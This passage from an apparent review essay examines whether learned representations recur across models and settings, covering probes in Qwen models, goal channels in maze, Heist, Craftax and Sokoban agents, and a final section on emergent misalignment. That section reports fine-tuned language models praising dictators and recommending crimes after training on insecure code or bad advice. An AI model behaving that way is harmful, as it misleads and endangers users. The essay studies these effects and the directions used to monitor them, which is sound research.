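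Ding and Zhang took a probe trained on CLADDER, the source of those stories, and applied it unchanged to CounterBench, a benchmark that replaces real causes and effects with nonsense words. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy was 0.844 on direct links and 0.913 on indirect ones, compared with 0.981 and 0.988 for probes trained on CounterBench. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that they chose layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, and accuracy was lower in other layers.

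| Layer | CounterBench, indirect links | CounterBench, direct links | Within CLADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.975 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.506 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.894 | 0.769 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.913 | 0.844 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.850 | 0.725 | 0.950 |

Within CLADDER, accuracy was high in all of these layers and slightly higher at layer 16, where transfer nearly failed, so it did not predict which layer would transfer. Transfer was good in several neighbouring layers, so the result at layer 24 is unlikely to be luck, though its exact figures are probably optimistic. Results were less encouraging across five paraphrases of the same questions. Probes fitted to each wording were at least 96% accurate on it, but their accuracy on the other wordings averaged 67% and sometimes fell to chance. That test used only layer 16, so it does not show how well the probes at layer 24 would handle paraphrase.

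The gap between the probe and the answers seems to show that the model encodes the right answer but fails to use it. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the format of the question, so they wrote more controlled stories that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these stories, the probe and the yes-or-no answers of Qwen2.5-14B were both right every time. The stories that give the best evidence that the probe reads causal direction therefore show no gap.

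The result also depends on the answer format. On the stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when asked directly whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when asked to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The information can evidently reach the output in one format but not in another. A claim that a network uses a variable therefore needs to specify the task, just as a claim that a representation recurs needs to specify the environment.

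Ding and Zhang also intervened on the activations at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They removed the main direction in which the two questions of a pair differed and measured how much the model's next-token predictions for the two questions still differed. The difference shrank by 96%, compared with 32% for a direction derived from nonsense stories and almost nothing for a random one. They conclude that the model uses the direction when it compares the questions.

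But removing the main difference between two sets of activations just before the output should make the outputs more alike, whatever that difference represents. Ding and Zhang also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could detect about the label, and the difference in predictions shrank by only 22%. Most of the difference in predictions therefore did not depend on linearly readable information about causal direction, which suggests that the main difference in activations mostly represented something else. Swapping only the component along the main direction between paired questions had no detectable effect on the yes-or-no answers.

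Evidence that models use truth directions is also mixed. Marks and Tegmark reported strong causal effects from directions found by the difference of means. When Ying and colleagues added a domain-specific truth direction to the activations, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Adding the domain-general direction slightly worsened its performance. There was thus the least evidence that the model used the direction that recurred most widely. We might expect this of a by-product, although adding a direction is only one kind of intervention.

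### A direction after reinforcement learning

Recurrence is a stricter test after further training than on new inputs to a frozen model, because training changes the model's weights. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public copy that someone else had trained further on school mathematics problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, with similar distributions of length, to fit a direction separating reasoning from factual recall in each of the 28 layers of both models.

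In both models, the best probe had an AUROC of 1.00. But the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, whether Nabi used differences of means or logistic regression. The similarity was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, then partly recovered.

| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Refit in each model and compare scores | AUROC of 1.00 in both | The distinction is decodable before and after |
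| Refit and compare directions | Average cosine of 0.45 | The direction changed but kept some relation to the old one |
| Transfer the old direction unchanged | Not run | Unknown |
| Intervene on the direction | Not run | Unknown |

The cosine of 0.45 is far below 1, as Nabi emphasises, but it is also far above what chance would produce. In a layer of 1,024 units, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.03, so 0.45 is about 14 standard deviations above zero. A cosine of 1 is also unrealistic to expect, because the directions are estimated imperfectly. Within the original model, the two methods of finding the direction agreed with an average cosine of only 0.85, and about 0.73 near layer 15, even though both separated the examples almost perfectly. Comparing directions estimated from two halves of the data would better show how high a cosine to expect.

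The old direction could still work in the new model despite a cosine of 0.45. If the two groups were six standard deviations apart along the new direction and the activations scattered equally in every direction, the groups would be 2.7 standard deviations apart along the old one, for an AUROC of 0.97. With the lowest cosine, 0.17, the AUROC would be 0.77. Real activations do not scatter equally, so the true AUROCs could be much lower or higher. Whether the old direction still works matters for a training method called DiRL, which finds such a direction once and keeps using it while reinforcement learning changes the model.

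The change may also have little to do with reasoning. By the final layer, the two models' activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.49, so much of the representation had changed. Nabi did not measure how far unrelated directions turned, which would show whether this one turned more than the rest. The label is also doubtful, because a classifier using only the prompts' words had an AUROC of 0.99. The signal that survived the training could be the difference between mathematical and trivia vocabulary.

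Ying and colleagues tested how well truth probes detected sycophantic answers in base models and in chat versions of the same models. The AUROC was lower in the chat versions, falling from 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama-70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 in Llama-8B. The probes' directions also became less similar to the direction for sycophancy. Because the researchers refitted the probes in each model, the drop shows that further training changed how the patterns for truth and sycophancy relate to each other, and can't come from applying an outdated direction.

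The missing transfer test for Nabi's pattern would take little work. It requires only the old direction and the new model's activations for the same 400 prompts, and Nabi saved both.

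## Goal representations in agents that solve mazes and puzzles

In a maze, a researcher can test fairly directly whether a network uses a representation of a place. If a pattern marks where the goal is, editing it to mark a different place should change where the agent goes.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran an early version of this test. They studied one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and at each step it receives a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes passed it and headed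 for the top-right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time.

A convolutional layer arranges its activations in grids called channels. It computes each channel by applying the same small set of weights at every position, so each unit mostly reflects one part of the picture. Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the network, the output of the first residual block in the second of its large blocks. This layer has 128 channels of 16 × 16 units, or 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around and picked out by eye 11 channels in which a spot of positive activation moved with it.

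Each of the 11 channels encodes the cheese's location by which of its 256 units is active. Each channel is therefore a distributed representation by itself, since no single unit carries the location, and the channels partly duplicate one another.

These channels track the cheese across mazes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network's design nearly guarantees that a cheese detector will work in any maze. A filter that responds to the cheese's yellow pixels in one corner responds to them in every other corner. Even an untrained copy of the network might have a few such channels. Bao and colleagues used random weights as a control for their truth probes, and the same control here would show how many of the 11 channels track the cheese because of training.

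Stronger evidence comes from resampling. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into a run on the first maze, and let the rest of that run continue. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers had chosen the channels by looking at their activations, so this test of the mouse's behavior was reasonably independent of the selection.

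If the channels affected the mouse only through the cheese's location, the 11% would be zero. A second measure makes the leftover effect look larger. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the change in the probabilities of the moves was as follows:

| Channels copied from another maze | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
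| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters for the chosen channels and apparently not for the others, but it accounts for only 0.38 of the 1.26 points, or about 30%. This measure may understate the location's importance, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice and a few forks decide the route.

The team also tested whether a "cheese vector" transfers between mazes. They computed this vector by subtracting the layer's activations without the cheese from its activations with the cheese. Subtracting the vector at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So the recurring pattern is specific to one location. There was no sign of a single direction for cheese, or for pursuing it, that worked wherever the cheese was.

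### Moving the mark

To redirect the mouse, Mini and colleagues set one unit of channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned on a single maze. The mouse often, but not always, went to the matching part of the maze, even though they had changed only one activation out of 32,768. The results depended heavily on the target.

Their success score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. This makes long and short routes comparable, but it can also make a failure look like a partial success. Suppose a route has four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the last is the turn that matters. The mouse takes the whole route only 22% of the time, yet the score is 0.68. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

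The score fell as the target lay farther from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. Part of this fall is unrelated to the edit, since the unedited mouse rarely goes to those squares either. The edit raised the average score at every distance compared with the unedited mouse, but it couldn't overcome the mouse's tendency to go to the corner when the target was far off the path. In the comments on an earlier post about the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a team member guessed, without anyone having run the statistics, that retargeting in the largest mazes would succeed about half of the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right one.

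Several results suggest that the representation is redundant. Turner and colleagues report that setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese. Editing several channels at once steered the mouse to a target more effectively than editing one, even when the single edit was larger. Placing real cheese at the target worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer from this that the network contains other cheese-tracking circuits that they had not found.

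That last inference is shakier than the other two. Real cheese produces a particular pattern in each channel, while the edit set one unit per channel to +1.0. The edit may have fallen short because it imitated those patterns poorly. Copying all 11 channels from a run with real cheese at the target would help distinguish a crude signal from a missing circuit.

### A belief about the cheese or a goal

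One reader of the post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and the channel changed exactly when the cheese moved.

The team gave two replies. The first was that motivation has to reduce to simple operations somewhere, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. On this view, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing the motivation. The second was that the channels do different jobs. Edits to channels 55 and 88 had similar effects, but an edit to channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel might start a separate computation that draws the mouse to the cheese under slightly different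 conditions.

The first reply makes the dispute partly about words, but it leaves open whether retargeting makes X the mouse's goal or leaves cheese as the goal and changes where the mouse's map puts it. Retargeting can't settle this, because both accounts predict that the mouse will go to X.

Other results better fit the idea that the network maps where the cheese is. The mouse sometimes ignored an edited activation, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a strong signal in the channel is not enough to produce pursuit. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector did nothing, which is odd if it encodes the strength of a desire, but unsurprising if it encodes the presence of cheese in a certain square, because the network already has that information.

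The different effects of channels 42 and 55 show that later layers use the channels in different ways, so the pursuit of the cheese happens in those layers, while the channels encode only where the cheese is. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would need much the same channels, but the rest of its network would use them differently. The interventions therefore showed that the 11 channels causally encode the cheese's location, but not that they represent a goal.

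The distinction matters for controlling more capable agents. The same reader argued that editing beliefs would not reliably control such an agent, because its plans would depend on the false belief in ways nobody could predict. The team agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control advanced AI and said they were more interested in how training produces motivation.

It is not known whether the channels recur in other networks. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of 13 of the trained networks, but not their channels. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was many steps away or far from the corner.

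### Several keys in Heist

Heist, like the maze, belongs to Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), each of which opens a lock, and then reaches a gem. A network that plays Heist has to represent which target comes next as well as where things are. To study how a network represents the next target, researchers trained a smaller network than the maze agent, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and looked for its equivalent of the cheese channels.

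They put one object at a time at the end of a T-shaped maze and replayed the same walk towards it. Instead of separate channels for each object, they found that the same channels responded to all of them at different strengths. In two of the later layers, a channel's average activity over the walk had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between objects, but the whole curve was higher for some objects than for others. (The first layer did have channels that detected particular objects.)

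Next, they built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could now go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed this preference.

| Layer | Number added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
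| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| An earlier layer | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

Although the edit was crude, it redirected the agent and left it able to navigate competently. It is less clear what this shows about how the network encodes the goal. Directing the agent to the red object required a negative number in one layer and a positive one in another. The researchers could not tell in advance which number would lead to which object, so they found the values by trying a range of them.

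A more local edit gives better evidence. Strongly negative activations covered the areas the agent had yet to visit and rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects were there, so the pattern marks places to visit rather than kinds of object.

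This mark is closer to a goal code than anything in the cheese channels, because it fades once the place no longer matters. But a key also disappears from the picture when the agent collects it, so the mark could show only where uncollected objects are visible. The fixed order is another confounder, because in ordinary play the red key is next only after the agent has collected the other two. A pattern that tracks progress through the game would therefore look the same as one that tracks the current target.

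Heist needed a new network, so channel 55 in one agent doesn't correspond to channel 55 in the other. The agents also encoded goals differently, since the maze agent had channels dedicated to its target, while the Heist agent used the same channels for several targets. Only the method of watching and editing channels carried over. The extra goals in Heist may explain the difference in encoding, but the two networks also differed in depth and in the variety of their training levels.

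### Probes and transplanted weights in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million parameters. Linear probes trained on its activations predicted with high accuracy which of several subgoals it was pursuing, but probes trained on the raw observation instead did just as well. Using the probes' directions to push the agent towards other goals did not work.

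*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly, but the baseline doesn't establish that. If the right subgoal is obvious from the observation, a probe will find it there whether or not the agent also computes it. The comparison shows that probing is uninformative here. The failed steering is better evidence, though it covers only one kind of intervention. The maze study would have the same problem if it relied on probes, because the cheese is visible in the pixels, but its case depends on resampling and retargeting.

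In a second approach, the researchers changed the agent's weights instead of its activations. They trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. They then took the weights that had changed most and copied them into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

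This shows that the agent can be controlled, but not that the original agent represented a goal. The transplanted weights came from an agent that had already learned to hunt cows, so they may only strengthen existing reflexes or add new ones. *Searching for Goals* also leans towards the reflex explanation. The method of probing for a goal and then steering with it carried over to Craftax, but neither the same units nor a similar code turned up there.

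### From path channels to the weights in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent convolutional network trained on this game. Its state has 96 channels across three layers, and they classified 59 of these as path channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box at that square to the right, perhaps many moves later.

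These channels represent a plan rather than a goal. The closest equivalent to the cheese channels is a set of eight other channels that mostly mark the targets and other objects.

Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps of the game, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. They then edited channels to make the agent take a different move, and compared the success rates of these edits with those for directions found by earlier probes.

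| What they edited | Success in changing the move |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

They attribute the probes' lower scores to weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect it. For boxes, the gap is about as large as the margins of error, so the evidence for this comes mostly from the agent's own movements.

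The study goes further than the others because it explains how the network builds the pattern. In simplified form, a filter that extends a path to the right computes

$$a_{t+1}(x)=w\,a_t(x-1)$$

where a(x) is the activation of the "box right" channel at square x. If the box's square is active, the next square becomes active one step later, then the one after it. Another filter works backwards from the target. Walls add negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing a dead end so that another route can emerge. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one wins.

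The formula may also explain why the network fails on large levels. Suppose w is 0.8. After ten squares, an activation of 1 has shrunk to 0.11, and the plan fades before it reaches the target. Multiplying w by 1.2 gives 0.96, and the activation after ten squares is then 0.66. (The value of w is invented, and the real network is not linear.) Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans fade this way on large levels. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. Because the explanation predicts how to repair a failure on levels unlike those used in training, it is much harder to dismiss as specific to the training levels.

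The researchers also examined four networks trained from other random starting points. They selected channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves, and found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each network. A search for predictive channels would be expected to find some, but this search did not use the weights that connect the channels. Those weights included filters that extend plans forwards and backwards in all four networks, and the mutual suppression was clear in most. The kind of code and much of the mechanism therefore recurred, though in different channels. All five networks had the same design and played the same game, and the comparison did not include the interventions.

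### A language model's map of the grid

A language model doesn't have channels laid out like the board, which make a spatial code easy to spot in the maze and Sokoban networks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text grids with one token per cell. The model had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to dense mazes.

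The researchers recorded activations at a few tokens just before the model began to reason. They combined each recording with a cell's coordinates and trained a probe to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor, or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produces a map, which they call a cognitive map, after the psychologist Edward Tolman's term for the maps he thought rats form of mazes.

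The probe, a small nonlinear network, classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It labelled the true goal cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. It was less accurate on walls. The decoded map therefore shows roughly where the agent and the goal are.

As the grids grew, the cell with the highest probability of being the goal was less and less often the actual goal. Even on 15 × 15 grids, though, the average error was under two steps.

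A linear probe managed only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, from which Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. This doesn't follow, because the linear probe would have failed on a perfectly linear code. Suppose that two units held the goal's exact coordinates, g₁ and g₂. To decide whether cell (x, y) is the goal, a probe has to compare the two pairs of numbers, for example through the squared distance

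$$(x-g_1)^2+(y-g_2)^2=x^2-2xg_1+g_1^2+y^2-2yg_2+g_2^2$$

The terms xg₁ and yg₂ multiply a coordinate by an activation. A linear probe can't compute these products because it can only add its inputs, each with a fixed weight. It can divide the grid into a few regions with straight edges, but it can't single out a goal cell surrounded by open floor. A fairer test would use linear regression to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone. Until someone runs that test, the gap between the two probes is weak evidence about whether the model encodes the goal's position linearly.

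Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which they take as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% figure needs a chance baseline, because on an open floor two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a mistaken move will often be optimal on a wrong map by chance. Shifting the goal on the real grid by a random amount the size of the decoding error would provide that baseline.

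The evidence that the model uses the map is weaker still. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Doing this in a single layer, at the kind of tokens where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so the effect there shows only that the model uses its prompt. The decoded map could be a copy that the model doesn't use, or one of several that it uses. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map also fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode.

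The method is the same as that used on the earlier agents. The representation, a blurred map of the agent and the goal, also loosely resembles theirs, but any network that can solve the task from a description of the grid needs some information about both locations.

### Why many mazes can count as one environment

Mazes from one generator differ in little besides their walls. In the cheese mazes, the mouse always starts at the bottom left, there is exactly one route between any two squares, and the single piece of cheese always looks the same and always ends the episode with a reward. A channel could track the cheese's colour, its location or its role as the goal, and because these coincide in every maze, testing more mazes from the same generator would not show which one it tracks. The extra mazes do rule out a pattern that depends on a particular arrangement of walls, which is useful,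 though that was never the most plausible alternative.

Deliberate changes can do better, as long as they break one coincidence at a time. Three accounts of a cheese channel make different predictions:

| Change | Colour detector | Map of the cheese | Code for the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese, keep the walls | Follows the cheese | Follows the cheese | Follows it if the mouse still pursues it |
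| Keep the cheese, rebuild the walls | Stays | Stays | Leaves the cheese if the mouse now heads elsewhere |
| Recolour the cheese | Disappears | Stays | Stays if the mouse still pursues it |
| Reward another object, leave the cheese | Stays on the cheese | Stays on the cheese | Moves to the new object |

Moving the cheese is the least useful experiment on its own, because all three accounts predict much the same result whenever the mouse goes to the cheese. Changing the walls is more informative. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes in which a longer route to the cheese makes the mouse far less likely to pursue it. If the spot in channel 55 is just as strong in both mazes, the channel does not encode the current goal. Checking this requires no retraining or intervention on the network.

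Rewarding a different object is the most decisive change, but for the maze network it requires further training, which alters the weights as well as the goal. Arghal and colleagues tested how some related changes affected their language model's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the agent's performance, but adding a useless key did distract it. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs where it had no purpose, and 75% of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. An object can therefore attract the agent without being its assigned goal, and a probe trained only on grids with a single attractive object could not distinguish the assigned goal from an object that merely attracts the agent.

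A researcher can change a language model agent's goal through the prompt, without changing its weights or environment. In a grid that contains a key and a goal square, one prompt could tell the agent to reach the key and another to reach the square. A representation of the objects' locations should be the same under both prompts, but a representation of the current goal should switch from one object to the other.

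## The claim that misaligned models share one internal direction

Fine-tuning is further training that, unlike a new prompt, changes a language model's weights. It can change far more of the model's behaviour than the training data covers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for generally bad behaviour caused by narrow bad training data. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

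The effect varies across questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then computed a misalignment direction in each of several fine-tuned models by taking differences between average activations. According to Li and colleagues' account of this 2025 work, directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) add in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that intervening along such directions changed behaviour, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

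The environments here are different training sets for one starting model. If the claim held for every kind of bad data, a developer could deal with all of them by monitoring or removing a single direction. But misalignment may not be a single variable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked 8 kinds of bad behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

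### Medical advice rewritten as code

The three advice datasets share a format as well as bad advice. In each, a user asks for a recommendation in ordinary prose and the assistant gives one. In the insecure-code dataset, the task is to complete a program. Li and colleagues suspected that this difference in format mattered, so they rewrote datasets in the other format and kept the content.

In one of these datasets, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the version rewritten as code, the user asks for a function called preferred_music_style(), and the function returns the same remark about recorders. Across the datasets and models tested, the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the prose versions.

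They then computed misalignment directions in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning on different datasets.

| Starting model | Training sets compared | Same format | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | No | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | No | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
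| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | No | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | No | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Olmo rows reproduce the 2025 claim for two advice datasets but contradict it for insecure code. They don't show that format is responsible for the difference, since medical advice and insecure code also differ in subject.

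The Qwen rows separate the effect of subject from the effect of format. Bad medical advice and odd tastes in music are almost unrelated subjects, yet their directions agree at 0.80 when both datasets are in prose. Rewriting the music dataset as code lowers that agreement to −0.12. A shared subject also raises agreement, since medical advice rewritten as code still agrees with the original at 0.46. When both subject and format differ, the directions show none of the positive agreement that a general misalignment direction should produce.

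Random vectors would have been a poor baseline for these results. By the earlier chance calculation, even the similarity of 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code is about 13 standard deviations above zero, so this pair would have counted as support for the convergence claim.

Noise could explain part of the drop. Models fine-tuned on code misbehave less, which leaves fewer misaligned answers to average and makes the direction less certain. Let r be the cosine that we would expect between two independent estimates of the same direction. The expected cosine between directions from models A and B is then roughly

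$$\text{observed cosine}=\text{true cosine}\times\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

If the reliability r were 0.9 for the medical model and 0.4 for its code version, a true cosine of 0.77 would be measured as 0.46. Li and colleagues do not report reliabilities, so the 0.46 may understate the real agreement. Noise is a much worse explanation for the −0.04, because the insecure-code direction would have to be almost pure noise, and such a direction would not have a cosine of 0.09 or more with the financial-advice direction in every layer.

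### How format can enter a misalignment direction

A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They measured how far each prompt's activations in the starting model lay from the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

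This figure can make the relation look stronger than it is for single prompts, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. If distance and harmfulness have a linear relation, a correlation of only about −0.23 between single prompts would become −0.73 between groups of 20. They also chose the best layer for each model. The relation still seems real, because the same procedure gave a correlation of only −0.07 before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

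For the three advice datasets, the prompts nearest the training data tended to be open-ended, such as requests for opinions or recommendations. The insecure code dataset showed no strong tendency of this kind. This suggests one way a misalignment direction could come to reflect format, although Li and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose that activations for open-ended and closed prompts differ by 5 units along one axis. In a model trained on medical advice, 80% of the misaligned answers and 40% of the aligned ones are replies to open-ended prompts. Subtracting one average from the other then leaves 0.4 × 5 = 2 units along that axis, which reflect the kind of prompt and not the badness of the answer. The same happens in a model trained on financial advice. Let each model's real misalignment component have length 1, and let these two components be perpendicular. The directions are

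$$(2,1,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(2,0,1)$$

and their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. The models seem to share a misalignment direction when all they share is a tendency to misbehave on open-ended prompts. In a model trained on insecure code, misaligned answers might be equally common for both kinds of prompt. Its direction would have nothing along the first axis, and its cosine with the other two could easily be zero.

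These numbers are invented, but they show why adding a third or fourth advice dataset could not have exposed the problem. Medical, financial and sports advice differ in subject but share a format, just as the photographs from the first orchard showed different apples but always paired ripeness with redness. Comparing misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts would remove this particular confound, because each kind of prompt would then count equally in both averages.

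### Removing another model's direction

A cosine is weak evidence of what a direction does in the model, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They removed a direction from the layer 32 activations of the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and measured the percentage of answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
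| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's direction | 15.28% |

If both models used the same misalignment direction, removing either estimate of it should have made the medical model behave better. Removing the insecure-code direction instead made that model behave more than three times as badly. So for this pair of datasets, the intervention and the cosine similarity both contradict the claim.

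The size of the increase needs a separate explanation. Removing one of two nearly perpendicular directions leaves the other almost unchanged, so the expected result was no change. The insecure-code direction may have carried something that restrained the medical model, such as a tendency to refuse. Or removing it may have made more of the answers coherent, since incoherent answers don't count towards the score. Li and colleagues don't report removing a random direction, which would show whether the rise is specific to insecure code or a common side effect of editing that layer.

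Misalignment directions also did poorly on new wordings within a single model. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight original questions. This hardly changed the meaning, but the harmfulness scores for a question spanned 51 to 74 points on average, on a 100-point scale. A misalignment direction computed from the chatbot prompts predicted these changes with a correlation of 0.69 in one model and −0.06 in another. A direction they fitted to the starting model's activations did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. That direction predicts which prompts will make a particular fine-tune misbehave, so its success doesn't depend on a direction common to all misaligned models.

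### A persona subspace in the untouched model

One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learns what kind of author it is imitating. Bad medical advice is evidence of a reckless author, and a reckless author also gives bad advice about money. If so, the model should have some representation of recklessness before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for this representation in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, across medicine, finance, sports and code.

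1. The model answers a question under a neutral instruction.
2. It reads that answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. The activations from the cautious reading are subtracted from those of the reckless one, in each of 24 layers.
4. With 12 questions per domain, this gives 288 difference vectors, and the four directions that best capture them form the domain's persona subspace.

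The answer is token-for-token identical in both readings, so the differences reflect what the model has read about the writer.

To compare two domains, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span their subspaces. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

which adds up the squared cosines between every column of U and every column of V and divides by four. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of four dimensions in a layer of 5,120 units have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

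The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the random baseline. But Nadaf also ran the same procedure with instructions about writing style, such as formal or casual, and about topic.

| Contrast in the instructions | Average overlap between domains | Multiple of the random null |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Style | 0.801 | about 1,030 |
| Topic | 0.455 | about 580 |

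Contrasts in style produce clearly more overlap than contrasts in persona, and contrasts in topic produce nearly as much. The factor of 657 is therefore almost no evidence about persona in particular, since any contrast between instructions seems to produce an overlap hundreds of times larger than chance.

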